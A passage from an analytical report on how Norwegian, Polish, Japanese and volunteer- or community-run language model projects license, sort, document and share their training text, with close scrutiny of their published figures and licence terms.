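The Mímir scores give this only limited support. Adding nonfiction to newspapers made almost no difference, and adding all books lowered the total score. But those models couldn't process long texts, so the experiment hardly tested the organisations' main argument. A better test would use models that can process a whole chapter at once, and tasks that require it.

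### The Borealis models

In May 2026 the National Library of Norway (2026) released Borealis, a family of models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. The library fine-tuned them from Google's Gemma 3 models, whose weights are public. Each size comes in a full version and an open version. The library trained only the full version on about 10,000 extra tasks made from licensed newspaper articles, in which the model writes a headline or an opening paragraph.

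The two sets of fine-tuning data are otherwise the same, so this comparison is cleaner than most of those in Mímir. The library found "slight improvements" in the full models on some measures, and expected larger differences only once it used the newspapers for pretraining. Ten thousand headlines and introductions are a small addition, so even a slight gain is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of what billions of words of newspaper text would do.

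On 10 August, the library launched the first models to use newspaper text in both pretraining and fine-tuning, according to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*. The models were trained and tested on two supercomputers, Olivia in Norway and LUMI in Finland (Sigma2, *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it*, 2026).

One of the new models is a preview with 26 billion parameters, released on 21 August. It starts from Gemma 4, and its description, NbAiLab's *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview*, gives an unusually detailed count of the words used to continue pretraining. Grouped by source, before any repetition, they are:

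| Source | Billion words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HPLT 3.0 | 13.1 | 37% |
| FineWeb2 and related web collections | 11.5 | 32% |
| PDF files from the web | 4.6 | 13% |
| Licensed newspapers | 3.5 | 10% |
| Code and mathematics | 1.6 | 5% |
| State documents, digitised books, Wikipedia and other | 1.5 | 4% |

The corpus has about eight words from general web collections for every word the state paid for. Nobody paid the owners of the web text or asked their permission. The collections probably include pages from Norwegian newspapers' websites. If so, articles from a newspaper that withdrew from the agreement might still be in the corpus, unless the library also removed the newspaper's site from HPLT and FineWeb2, which the model's description doesn't mention.

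Newspapers supply 29% of the words in Nynorsk, the less common of Norway's two written standards, compared with 13% of those in Bokmål. The library repeated all the Nynorsk text ten times, which raised its share of the whole mixture from 3% to 23%. This should make the model much better at Nynorsk, but it also makes the model more likely to reproduce text from a small Nynorsk paper than from a big one in Oslo.

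The agreement has contributed almost no Sámi text so far, and paying the mainstream press can't make up for a shortage of Sámi newspapers. The newspapers contain about 82,000 words labelled as Northern, Southern or Lule Sámi. The whole corpus has 42 million words of Northern Sámi alone, mainly from the web and specialised Sámi collections, with some from the state websites in Målfrid.

NbAiLab gives no test scores for the preview and warns that it hasn't made the model fully safe. To find out whether the licensed text was worth having, the library would need to train a second copy of Gemma 4 on the same mixture without the newspapers. This would repeat, on a larger scale, the comparison it made in May.

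### Limits on using the models

Anyone may use the full Borealis models for free, including commercially, under a licence that the library adapted from Apache 2.0, a common permissive software licence. Because of the restrictions it added, the licence isn't open source by the usual definition. The National Library of Norway's *FAQ on the model license* (2026) explains the two main ones: users may not deliberately make a model reproduce its training text, and they may not use a model to run a service whose main purpose is to give people access to the licensed newspapers' content, for example through summaries that replace the originals.

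Developers who build on a model must pass these restrictions on to their own users. The library has promised Kopinor that it will look for breaches, send warnings and end the licence of anyone who ignores the warnings. Enforcement may work against a company with a public news app, but it will be harder against someone who runs a downloaded copy on a private computer.

The publishers in the agreement have exempted themselves from one of the licence's conditions, apparently the ban on competing news services, but the exemption applies only to those that haven't withdrawn their text. A publisher that wants to build a news chatbot on Borealis therefore has a reason not to withdraw.

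### What Borealis inherits from Google

In the contract's preamble, the library and Kopinor describe generative AI as dominated by global technology giants and "largely based on unlawful use of copyrighted works". The aim was to give Norway a lawful alternative, but every Borealis model described above is built on a model from one of those companies, and the contract expressly excludes any training that a base model had before the library received it.

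The library's IT director, Wilfred Østgulen, said at the August launch that Norway had to start from Google's open models to have a chance at all, as Nygård-Hansen reports in *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles* (2026). Mímir's results support this view. Its models did much better when they started from Mistral than from scratch, although the report notes that this harmed performance on some tasks. Nygård-Hansen argues that Norway now controls its own training text and where the models run, but still depends on an American company for the base model.

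Google hasn't published the corpus it used to train Gemma. Norwegian novels and newspaper articles may be in it, and their authors have no way to find out. If Borealis reproduces an article word for word, the newspaper can't easily tell whether the model learned it from the library's licensed copy or from Google's corpus. Deleting the article from the library's corpus would remove only one of the two possible sources. Borealis could also imitate a Norwegian novelist's books, even though the book agreement has never come into force.

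This also makes it harder to justify the payment by how much the text improves the model. Mímir found that protected text helped most clearly in models trained from scratch, but the library doesn't build Borealis that way. In the Mistral models, which are the closest comparison, the benefit almost disappeared. That result might not carry over to Gemma 4, which is a different and newer model, but there is no obvious reason to expect a larger gain when the base model is already better at Norwegian.

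The state could still have good reasons to pay that don't depend on test scores. It would be odd for a public library to take newspapers' work without permission while the government says it wants to protect journalism, and a signed agreement makes it less likely that someone will force the models offline, as happened to GEITje. But the newspapers' consent is the legal basis for only the last stage of training, so "trained on licensed text" accurately describes that stage, not the whole model.

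The library could start from a base model with a documented corpus, such as OLMo or Apertus. It would then know what text the model was trained on and could remove Norwegian newspapers from the corpus before measuring what the licensed text adds. However, it might have to accept a weaker model.

### A corpus that outsiders cannot read

Outsiders checking Borealis can download HPLT and FineWeb2, read the fine-tuning tasks for the open models, and see how many words each source supplied in each language. They can't read the newspaper corpus, because the contract gives the library no right to share it. Publishers that sell access to their archives were unlikely to grant that right.

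The licence bans services that replace the licensed newspapers, so users need to know which newspapers those are. In its June FAQ, the library promises a list, but the brackets where the link should be are empty. Greger's article in the journalists' trade magazine lists the papers that receive money, but not how much each company gets, which the publishers' association and the union declined to disclose.

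A columnist who wants to know whether the corpus contains one of her articles has no search tool like the one BigScience built for ROOTS. She might give Borealis the article's opening sentences to see whether it continues with her words, but the licence forbids deliberately recreating training text. Research institutions can receive the models for internal research without these licence terms, so a university could run the test for her.

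## Poland and Japan: corpora sorted by what each text may be used for

Norway's library made two versions of Borealis, one with licensed newspaper text and one without. Developers in Poland and Japan apply the same idea to whole corpora, sorting their sources by permitted use before training. This determines which models they can release, on what terms, and which text they can share.

### Two sets of rules in Poland

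PLLuM (Polish Large Language Model) is a family of models that six Polish universities and research institutes built with money from the Ministry of Digital Affairs. The first models came out in early 2025. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a legal analysis that gave the project one set of rules for research and a stricter set for models that anyone may use.

Polish copyright law lets universities and institutes use published works for research without asking permission. They may copy short works whole, but only fragments of longer ones. The law doesn't define a fragment, and according to the analysis, 10% or 90% of a book might count in practice. Only an identified group of researchers may have access to the text, and nobody may use it for profit.

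Developers may train a model for general use only on text that is licensed, text whose copyright has expired, or text that copyright doesn't cover, such as laws and patent specifications. If the project collected a text under the research rule, it needs new permission to use that text in an open model. The consortium asked more than 50 publishers, associations and other bodies for licences.

The second set of rules reflects Polish law before Poland adopted the EU's text and data mining exception. The analysis discusses a draft from February 2024, and parliament adopted the exception later that year. A developer starting now could therefore argue for a much larger commercial corpus, though some big publishers would still be off limits. Ringier Axel Springer Polska, for example, forbids text mining for AI on its website.

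Project partners register each source they want to add. Data stewards then collect its legal and technical details, and a committee of stewards and AI ethics experts decides whether the project may acquire it. The terms of use go into a metadata file that stays with the text.

### How much text was left

It is surprisingly hard to tell how much text passed the stricter rules. Kocoń and colleagues give three different pairs of figures, in billions of tokens:

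| Part of the report | All text | Text for commercially usable models |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter on the corpus | 140 | 5 |
| Introduction to the training chapter | 180 | 8 |
| Description of the base models | 140 | 30 |

Depending on which pair of figures is used, the project could use between 4% and 21% of its text in commercial models. Programs split text into tokens differently, which might explain some of the variation, but hardly a gap this large. The total is also uncertain. The training chapter gives 140 billion tokens after deduplication, but the detailed counts for the deduplicated research corpus add up to only 63 billion.

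The third class, the open corpus, has 3.9 billion tokens, and the project intends to share it with the public. It only partly overlaps with the text for commercial models. The two can differ because a publisher may allow training but forbid redistribution, while a non-commercial licence may allow sharing but not use in a commercial model. Kocoń and colleagues call all these classes provisional, pending further legal advice.

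The text that can be shared is very different from the rest. The counts in this table are the report's detailed figures by channel, which add up to just 1.5 billion tokens for the open corpus.

| Channel | Research corpus | Open corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | 98.8% | 37% |
| Spoken | 0.8% | 37% |
| Legal and official | 0.2% | 13% |
| Books | 0.1% | 9% |
| Unknown | under 0.1% | 4% |

The research corpus is almost entirely web text, most of which the project can't share. It is supposed to include the open corpus, but by these counts it contains less text from books, perhaps because the team counted one of the two before removing duplicates.

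### What the smaller corpus cost

The project released models of both kinds. It trained those with "nc" (non-commercial) in their names on the full corpus, and the others, which companies may use, on the openly licensed part. Kocoń and colleagues tested the models on 59 tasks, most of which the project had written itself, and scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Model | Full corpus, non-commercial | Openly licensed text, commercial use allowed |
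|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters, after instruction training | 0.659 | 0.656 |
| Built on Mixtral, after preference training | 0.664 | 0.642 |

These are small losses for giving up at least three-quarters of the text. All the models started from base models that the French company Mistral had already trained on far more text than the project could collect. In Norway's Mímir experiment, extra text also made little difference to a model built on Mistral.

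Neither row is a clean comparison, though. The commercial 12-billion-parameter model had an extra final stage of pretraining on about 500 million tokens of carefully chosen text, and the non-commercial one apparently did not. Kocoń and colleagues found that this stage greatly improved models, so it may partly hide how much the smaller corpus weakened the commercial model.

More seriously, the Mixtral row in the list of instruction-trained models shows the commercial version as a descendant of the *non-commercial* base model. If that is right, a model that companies may use freely has learned from text the project was allowed to use only for research, and the sorting failed at the last step. The entry may well be a typing error, since the neighbouring cells contain question marks where the training settings should be, but an outsider can't tell whether it is.

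The project also trained a model from scratch on the full corpus. The model produced grammatical Polish but often made things up, and models of similar size clearly outperformed it. The team attributed this to a shortage of text and went back to building on other developers' models. As with Borealis, the legal sorting therefore covers only the last part of a PLLuM model's training text.

### Filtering by quality and by viewpoint

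The team trained a classifier to remove poor text, using 2,520 documents that people had marked as good or bad. Files with a high rate of banned words go to a data steward for review and are not deleted automatically, which is a less strict use of a word list than C4's.

The team also gathered text in Ukrainian, Lithuanian, Russian and Belarusian. From this text it excluded biased or propagandistic material, particularly from Russia and Belarus, but kept translated Polish texts that convey "Polish historical and political perspectives". This means a state-funded project chose between political viewpoints, though many Poles would support the choice. An outsider would need the list of rejected texts to judge whether the team distinguished propaganda from perspective fairly.

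### Instructions and judgements written by people

After pretraining, the team fine-tuned the models on 77,574 instructions with answers. People wrote or adapted 38,106 of these, including some translations from English and more than 3,500 long dialogues. The team converted another 33,789 from existing language datasets and generated the remaining 5,679 with other models. It kept the last group small because a model trained on another model's output can pick up its biases, and because some developers forbid using their models' output for training.

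For the next stage, annotators compared answers from several models. About 40% of the annotators were project staff, and the rest were external workers hired through a company. Every annotator first practised on 100 examples with known ratings. Only trained staff at one of the institutes, NASK, saw prompts about hateful or otherwise harmful subjects.

In the main task, an annotator ranked four answers to the same question. Each ranking yields up to

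(4 × 3) / 2 = 6

pairs of a better and a worse answer. If all four were bad, the annotator could write a fifth, which raised the maximum to ten. In this way 8,757 rankings produced 55,067 pairs. Ratings of single answers added 2,307 more, for a total of 57,374. The report's abstract gives 100,000, another figure that doesn't match.

Preference training changed the models far more than the choice of corpus did. In the non-commercial 12-billion-parameter model, it cut the rate of unsafe answers to prompts designed to provoke them from 77.6% to 1.0%, while refusals of harmless questions rose from 0.6% to 3.3%. Training on the project's own Polish judgements worked better than training on existing English ones or on a mixture of the two, both of which tended to produce unnatural phrasing. The team kept only about 5% of its machine-translated English examples after people checked them.

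Kocoń and colleagues describe a public release of "the models and training data", but their list of contributions gives web addresses for the models and a demonstration page, not for the instructions or the preference pairs. A detailed account of how people produced this data is useful to other developers, but readers can't use it to check what the annotators wrote or which answers they preferred.

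### Bielik's single rule

Poland has a second family of models, Bielik, which grew out of a volunteer project called SpeakLeash. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) credits SpeakLeash's members with gathering a large amount of Polish text and setting up the partnership with Cyfronet, the computing centre that supplied the machines.

Bielik's developers applied a single permission test instead of sorting text into classes. According to *Bielik 7B v0.1* (2024), the paper on the first model, they removed documents from sites whose terms explicitly forbade training language models, even if robots.txt allowed crawling. After quality checks, 22 billion tokens of Polish remained, and the team added English text to reach 36 billion.

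Unlike the Apertus filter, this rule would remove the baker's story if the Frisian newspaper stated its ban on AI training only in its terms of use. But the rule is still opt-out.

The two Polish projects also document different things. PLLuM records its grounds for holding each text. Bielik's rule concerns refusals, so a publisher can read its own site's terms to work out whether its pages should be in the corpus, but it can't tell from them whether the developers noticed a ban.

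On PLLuM's own tests, a later Bielik model with 11 billion parameters scored 0.591, below the commercial PLLuM model of similar size. In a separate PLLuM evaluation, the same Bielik model scored 0.88 for factual accuracy, against 0.76 for PLLuM's non-commercial 12-billion-parameter model. Neither team's models were clearly better, and the teams' methods differ in too many ways to tell what the more elaborate sorting contributed.

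### LLM-jp's five levels

LLM-jp is an open Japanese collaboration across many organisations, founded by the computer scientist Sadao Kurohashi. Its founding paper, *LLM-jp* (2024), names the people who built each part of the early corpora, those who prepared a platform for publishing the corpus, and those who studied how much of it the models had memorised.

Its latest models, LLM-jp-4, come in sizes of 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. The team trained both from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens, so they don't inherit another company's undisclosed corpus in the way that PLLuM and Borealis do. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, explain that every source has one of five release levels:

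| Level | Training internal models | Training public models | Showing extracts in a search tool | Redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| L2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| L3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| LX | yes | no | no | no |
| LZ | no | no | no | no |

The levels separate uses that people often group together as "permission". A newspaper might let a model learn from its archive but object to a search tool showing readers whole paragraphs, because they could then skip the newspaper. L3 fits that case. LX serves the same purpose as Poland's research corpus, and LLM-jp keeps LX text out of its public models.

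Liu and colleagues publish the level and the size of each source used for pretraining. The Japanese part has about 645 billion tokens:

| Japanese text | Billion tokens | Share | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl and FineWeb2 | 433.5 | 67% | L1 |
| Other web collections | 81.8 | 13% | L1, except one at L2 |
| Patents | 60.8 | 9% | L1 |
| WARP, the national library's web archive | 53.2 | 8% | L1 |
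| Ceek.jp News | 12.5 | 2% | L3 |
| Wikipedia, parliamentary minutes, laws, research records and old books | 2.8 | under 1% | L1 |

The L2 source is NWJC, a web corpus of 25.7 billion tokens. NWJC and the news collection together make up 6% of the Japanese text. LLM-jp is allowed to redistribute the other 94% and all of the text in other languages.

Most of that 94% comes from ordinary websites whose owners were not asked for permission. In Poland, the same kind of text would usually stay in the research corpus. An L1 label therefore means that LLM-jp considers itself free to pass the text on, but it is not evidence that the writer or publisher agreed.

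The 6% also counts for more in training than its size suggests, because the team sampled smaller sources such as the news collection at twice the rate of Common Crawl. Based on the published sampling weights, the model was trained on each news article about four times. This repetition makes the model more likely to reproduce articles word for word, and outsiders can't get the articles from LLM-jp to compare with its output.

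### Text that other models helped to make

LLM-jp also sorts data by the models that helped produce it. Its developers reject a dataset, even one with a permissive licence, if its makers used a model whose terms restrict how its output may be used, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama.

The rule led the team to rebuild two existing corpora. One was FineWeb-Edu, a popular English corpus of educational pages selected by a classifier trained on Llama's grades for 450,000 pages. The team had Qwen3, an openly licensed Chinese model, grade the same pages, trained a new classifier on those grades and ran it on all 24.5 billion documents in FineWeb. The last step took about a day and a half on 128 high-end chips. The team rebuilt a mathematics corpus in a similar way, and the new version had 67 billion tokens, down from 79 billion.

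This removes a legal risk for anyone who uses LLM-jp-4. It leaves the question of consent mostly open, because Qwen3's makers haven't published their training corpus either. GPT-NL has the same problem with the Microsoft model it used to paraphrase Wikidata sentences. The LLM-jp-4 team requires open licences for the data it uses between pretraining and fine-tuning, but four large sets of synthetic code came under Nvidia's own data access agreement, which may not count as an open licence.

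Unlike the GPT-NL team, the LLM-jp team accepts share-alike text, including Wikipedia, and still releases its models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The team evidently doesn't think a model has to carry the licence of its training text.

### What Japanese law allows

LLM-jp's levels can permit as much as they do partly because of Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since 2019. It lets anyone use a work, as far as necessary, if the purpose isn't to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it or to let others enjoy them. The article lists data analysis as an example. A program that counts word patterns in a novel doesn't enjoy it in the sense that a reader does.

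The article covers companies as well as universities, and developers don't have to pay or notify anyone. It gives copyright owners no general right to opt out, unlike the EU's exception for general text and data mining, so a Japanese newspaper that objects to training has a weaker position than a Dutch one.

Japan's copyright exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, given the kind of work and how it is used. The standard example is a database that its owner sells for data analysis, since copying it for free would destroy the market for it. A robots.txt block doesn't end the exception by itself, but 2024 guidance from the Agency for Cultural Affairs suggests that the block can matter if it shows that the owner plans to sell such a database.

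The exception also does not apply to a developer who trains a model to reproduce the creative parts of an author's books, because readers are then meant to enjoy them. Article 30-4 covers only training, so ordinary copyright law applies if the finished model reproduces a protected text. Privacy law is separate, so Article 30-4 would neither help nor harm a Japanese baker in the same position as the Frisian one.

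LLM-jp's selection rules refer to Japanese copyright law without naming the article, but its levels fit this distinction well. Training is the easiest use to defend. Showing extracts or distributing copies lets people read the text, and L2 and L3 restrict those uses.

The law doesn't require developers to disclose what they trained on, but LLM-jp publishes its sources, their levels and sizes, how often it sampled each one, and its training settings. It also requires that whoever first built a dataset complied with the law, so a collection copied from a pirate library shouldn't qualify, even if LLM-jp's own use of it might be lawful.

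### Duplicates, quality and toxic Japanese text

The team removed duplicates across the whole Japanese corpus but otherwise prioritized size, because it had only a few hundred billion tokens of Japanese web text. It applied the educational classifier only to English, where it dropped the lowest-scoring 8.9 trillion tokens. Japanese pages about food or fashion may therefore have been more likely to be kept than similar English pages.

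Liu and colleagues describe no filter for toxic Japanese text in their account of the new corpus. Some sources had already been filtered. FineWeb2, for example, excludes a list of adult websites. Naoaki Okazaki, who worked on the Japanese project Swallow, also advised LLM-jp's early corpus builders. Swallow blocked whole websites that contained too many banned expressions, but Liu and colleagues don't make clear whether the new corpus uses similar thresholds.

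Most of the documented safety work comes after pretraining. The team fine-tuned the models on AnswerCarefully, a Japanese set of 1,462 risky questions with careful answers. A model rewrote the answers in most other sources, but the team kept AnswerCarefully's original answers and generated only the reasoning that leads up to them. The team repeated the set 16 times, but it still made up only 0.2% of the fine-tuning text.

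On 336 test questions from the same project, the larger LLM-jp-4 model scored 3.70 out of 5 for safety. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b scored 3.55, and the older GPT-4o scored 4.00. Another language model assigned the scores, so small differences mean little. Nobody has trained a second LLM-jp-4 on text filtered for toxicity, so it is unknown whether a filter would have helped or only removed more Japanese text.

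### Whether sorting lets outsiders check more

Sorting helps outsiders only if the developer publishes the label for each source, as LLM-jp does. A publisher can see that Ceek.jp News is in the corpus, that the public models were trained on it and that LLM-jp is not allowed to redistribute it. Anyone can also download FineWeb2 and look for their own pages. Liu and colleagues go further and use only resources that others can obtain or rebuild from public information, so even the closed 6% should be possible to approximate.

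PLLuM keeps more detailed records than LLM-jp but publishes less of them. According to its legal analysis, an up-to-date *internal* database of works is enough to demonstrate compliance if someone asks. The research exception requires the text to stay within a closed group, so the models trained on the most text are also the hardest to check. The ministry has since published a newer base model, with the public summary of training content that EU law requires. The page *PLLuM 2512 Base* from AIAL, a Dublin research lab that grades such summaries, had no grades yet.

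The two projects also differ in which post-training data they release. LLM-jp publishes the preference pairs for both of its models, along with the fine-tuning data whose licences allow it. The unpublished data probably includes ichikara-instruction, a set of Japanese instructions written by people, which LLM-jp uses under a contract that lets it release the trained models. In both countries, instructions that people wrote carefully are among the hardest data for outsiders to get.

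LLM-jp's openness doesn't seem to have hurt its performance in Japanese much. On its own test suite, the larger model averaged 0.605, about the same as gpt-oss-20b at 0.604 and the small Qwen3-8B at 0.608. In English it scored 0.650, behind their 0.704 and 0.714. These are small models from 2025. The team didn't train a version without the L2 and L3 text, so these scores, unlike PLLuM's, can't show how much the restricted sources contributed.

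Neither scheme has a category for the people a text describes. If a Polish newspaper signed a licence, a story like the Frisian baker's could go into a commercial model. A similar story from a Japanese newspaper on the open web would probably be L1, which would let LLM-jp distribute copies. PLLuM has a program that masks names in questions and answers, but it runs separately, between the user and the model, so someone who downloads only the model doesn't get it.

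## Text written by volunteers and held by language communities

PLLuM's staff wrote thousands of instructions for fine-tuning, but the project doesn't seem to have published them. Two international projects, OpenAssistant and Aya, asked volunteers to write similar text and then released it for free.

Unlike a crawler, a project that works with volunteers can tell people what their text is for, ask whether they agree and credit them by name. These volunteers wrote the text themselves, while BigScience's participants mostly catalogued other people's writing. But volunteers are few, and OpenAssistant and Aya together released only about 413,000 pieces of text, many of them a few sentences long, while a single Common Crawl release has over 2 billion pages. Volunteers also differ a lot from the other speakers of their languages.

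### OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant was an attempt to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. LAION, the German association whose image dataset was at issue in the Hamburg copyright case, ran the project's website and collected text there from January to November 2023. One volunteer wrote a request, another answered it as the assistant, and others rated and ranked the answers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports over 13,500 volunteers by the first release in April 2023.

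Open Assistant grew out of the English-speaking open-source community, and well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning publicised it, which brought in a lot of Spanish text. According to its dataset page, the final release has 135,174 messages in finished conversations, 69% of them in English or Spanish. The release has 72 messages in Dutch, 44 in Danish and one in Swedish. Writing opening requests was popular, but answering them took research, so 44,550 of the 70,642 conversations in the full release never got beyond the first message.

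Kilcher and colleagues write that volunteers were fully informed that they were contributing to a public dataset. The legal terms were less clear. LAION's *Terms of Service*, still online in a copy of the site, give the purpose as scientific, yet LAION released the text under Apache 2.0, which allows any commercial use. The terms also state that the texts users enter and the AI's output "do not give rise to any works protected by copyright". That may be true of the output, but a volunteer who writes a careful page about tenancy law probably owns the copyright in it, whatever the terms say. The terms include no request for a licence from volunteers, so LAION seems to have relied on implied permission. That may well be enough for people who knew that the project was open, but LAION could have asked for a licence more easily than most developers could.

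Volunteers reviewed each other's work. Under the settings in the paper, three people checked each message for spam, personal data, hate speech and quality, and three ranked the competing answers to a request. A program combines the rankings by comparing the answers in pairs. It accepts the clearest results first and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. If two people rank the answers A, B, C and the third ranks them B, A, C, then A and B each beat C by three votes to none and A beats B by two to one, so the final order is A, B, C.

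The rules on harmful content were permissive. Volunteers could not write anything that encouraged violence or was illegal in Germany, the UK, the US or their own country. They were supposed to answer questions on risky subjects, such as medicine or chemistry, with a warning rather than refuse. They had to leave out personal information about other people unless it was already public, so a volunteer could have written about the Frisian baker's stroke, which the newspaper had reported.

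People applied these rules, so moderation required reviewers but not a toxicity classifier for each language. A classifier for five languages later gave deleted messages an average score of 1.4% for sexual content, compared with 0.2% for messages that were kept. Even the deleted messages scored low because moderators also removed messages for poor quality or a wrong language label.

The final release includes a separate file of 19,296 messages that moderators deleted or reviewers rejected. The file is useful for studying moderation, but it could also keep someone's personal details public after a volunteer posted them by mistake and a moderator deleted the message.

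Each message also carries an ID for its writer instead of a name, so anyone can collect everything one volunteer wrote. If a single message reveals who the person is, the others are no longer anonymous either. The IDs also let researchers see how unevenly people contributed. Kilcher and colleagues found that a small number of very active users wrote a significant part of the dataset. Of the 270 volunteers who answered a survey, 89% were men, and the median age was 26. The team advertised the survey on Discord, a chat service, so it mostly reached the keenest contributors, but they probably wrote much of the text.

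### Aya

Cohere For AI, the research lab of the Canadian company Cohere, recruited volunteers by language for its Aya project. "Language Ambassadors" looked for other speakers and helped them take part. At first, people needed a Discord account, but few people in some countries use Discord, so the team added a Google login. It also made the site work on phones, which 46% of users relied on. The resulting dataset, described in *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024), has a much better spread of languages than OpenAssistant.

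| | OpenAssistant | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | over 13,500 by the first release | 2,997 registered |
| Text released | 208,584 messages | 204,114 requests with answers |
| Largest language | English, 41% | Malagasy, 7% |
| Men | 89% of survey respondents | 68% of registered users |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

The Aya team released a language only if it had at least 50 contributions, which left 65 languages. The median language had 15 contributors, but 12 languages had five or fewer, and Zulu and Sindhi had one each. A model fine-tuned on Aya's Sindhi examples would learn one person's vocabulary, interests and opinions as if they were typical of the language.

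This also weakened the review system, in which contributors edited and rated other people's work in the same language. Sindhi had only one active contributor, so no one else could review that person's work. One person submitted 3,684 wrongly formatted examples in English, Somali and Arabic, using the first part of a passage as the request and the rest as the answer.

Halfway through, the team introduced a public score based on ratings from other contributors. The team's guidelines also encouraged people to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Answers got longer, and editing lengthened them by 25% on average. Reviewers also tended to approve longer examples, but the correlation was only 0.27, so length accounted for about 7% of the variation in approval. Some of the extra length may have been padding.

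Events outside the project also affected which languages were included and how much text they had. Burmese started with 35 motivated volunteers, who withdrew as civil war spread in Myanmar, and the project's Armenian ambassador also had to leave because of a conflict. Nobody was paid, but the organisers sent T-shirts to thank committed volunteers. They couldn't get shirts to Somalia or Yemen, and shipping one to Palestine would have cost 294 dollars.

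Aya discloses more about its contributors than OpenAssistant does. Contributors gave their country, languages, dialects, gender and age range when they registered. Cohere For AI publishes a contributor ID with every example and a separate demographics file that uses the same IDs. This lets outsiders check which groups are missing from the data, which is impossible with web text. But the ID gives little privacy in a language with only one contributor, because anyone who knows who the volunteer was can find all of their work.

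The 204,114 examples are also a tiny part of what the project released. The larger Aya Collection has 513 million examples. Programs produced 99.96% of them by translating existing datasets or fitting them into templates. A developer who says a model was trained on "Aya" may mean this larger collection.

### Withdrawing a contribution

Volunteers can stop contributing and may be able to have the original copy deleted, but they can't recall copies that others have downloaded. Both projects used the Apache licence, which is irrevocable.

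Open Assistant's *Privacy Policy* let people revoke their consent at any time, but anything LAION had already done with their data remained lawful. They could also ask for erasure, unless it would seriously impair scientific research. If LAION had already published the data, it had to take reasonable steps to pass the request on to others who held it. But anyone may copy and republish the dataset, so LAION could hardly know whom to tell. A developer who does receive a request can use the IDs to find and delete all of that person's messages.

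Common Voice is Mozilla's collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud. In 2025 it had 30,000 hours of speech from 750,000 people, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Mozilla Common Voice* (2025). The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Mozilla Common Voice dataset* notes that the project keeps a list of downloaders for deletion requests and tries to limit copying to other sites. It releases the recordings under CC0, according to git.law's summary of its privacy notice. Under CC0, people give up their copyright as far as the law allows, so no one can use copyright to make a downloader delete a recording. Any duty to delete has to come from data protection law or from terms the downloader accepted.

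The Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction* says one problem with current practice is that individuals have no realistic way to remove their data from models. As with GPT-NL, a developer can at best leave the text out of the next version, which requires the project to continue. OpenAssistant shut down in October 2023 because it could no longer justify the work of running its servers and moderation, Willison reports in *OpenAssistant is Completed*.

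### Te Hiku Media and the Māori language

Some communities don't give out copies of their data because they can't get them back. Te Hiku Media, a radio and technology organisation in the far north of New Zealand, belongs collectively to five iwi, or Māori tribes. It needed recordings to build speech recognition for te reo Māori, the Māori language. Staff first explained the purpose to elders and recorded them at the station. They then ran a public campaign in which more than 2,500 people signed up within ten days and provided over 300 hours of speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.

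Te Hiku Media holds this material under its Kaitiakitanga licence, which makes Te Hiku the guardian, or kaitiaki, of recordings rather than simply their owner. It promises to use recordings from its pronunciation app, Rongo, only in ways that fit the licence's values and Māori custom and that help to revitalise the language. It may train its own models on them.

Te Hiku Media therefore decides on behalf of the five iwi, and other people must keep to the purposes it sets, which are narrow for some tools. Under the licence for Kaituhi, its transcription service, whoever uploads material remains its guardian, but Te Hiku forbids anyone to use the service to build Māori datasets or language models. Te Hiku also says the licence is unfinished and will change, so contributors have to rely more on the organisation than on the licence's current wording.

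No court seems to have ruled on the licence, and a judge might struggle with a contract that depends on whether a use fits Māori custom. In practice, Te Hiku controls the recordings by keeping them. When technology companies tried to buy the rights, it refused. In *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*, Gazibara quotes Peter-Lucas Jones of Te Hiku as saying that people who had beaten the language out of his grandparents' generation "want to sell our language back to us as a service".

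This control covers only Te Hiku's own collection, because a licence binds people who get recordings from Te Hiku but not a company that finds Māori speech elsewhere on the web. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* links to the organisation's critique of Whisper, an OpenAI speech recognition model, which the critique calls a case study in colonisation.

It is also unclear who should speak for a language that many iwi share. Te Hiku gives that role to an organisation that five iwi own. According to *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), a researcher named Keegan thinks a new Māori voice model should be held by the three iwi of Katipa, whose voice it apparently reproduces, and not by the university. Keegan is discussing guardianship with them and has not released the model publicly. A company in Wellington donated a year of hosting and computing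 power, but after that someone will have to pay for these, which public release would have avoided.

### Esethu and isiXhosa

The Esethu licence, from South Africa, allows people to copy data but requires some of those who profit from the data to pay. In *The Esethu Framework*, Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) tested the licence on a small collection in isiXhosa, which has about 8 million native speakers. The project paid eight people to read articles from a government magazine aloud for a total of 10 hours.

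| User | What the user owes |
|---|---|
| Anyone with a non-commercial purpose | Credit, and the same licence on anything adapted from the data |
| An African company | A request for a commercial licence, but no fee |
| Any other company | A request for a commercial licence, and a fee |

A company counts as African if it is registered and based in an African country, or if its largest shareholding is African. All proceeds must pay for new datasets in isiXhosa or other African languages.

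Rajab and colleagues object that ordinary open licences treat all users as equally able to benefit, when a foreign company with money and computers can do far more with free data than a start-up in the Eastern Cape. They want native speakers to keep ownership. But in the parts of the commercial agreement that they publish, two organisations make the decisions and one of them receives the money, while speakers benefit from paid work but have no vote.

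The paper's financial projection is also hard to follow. Rajab and colleagues suggest that licence income could expand the collection from 10 hours to 893 in a year. They assume a monthly income of 1% of what the first 10 hours cost, growing by 20% each quarter. Taken literally, the income for the year would be

3 × (1% + 1.2% + 1.44% + 1.728%) ≈ 16%

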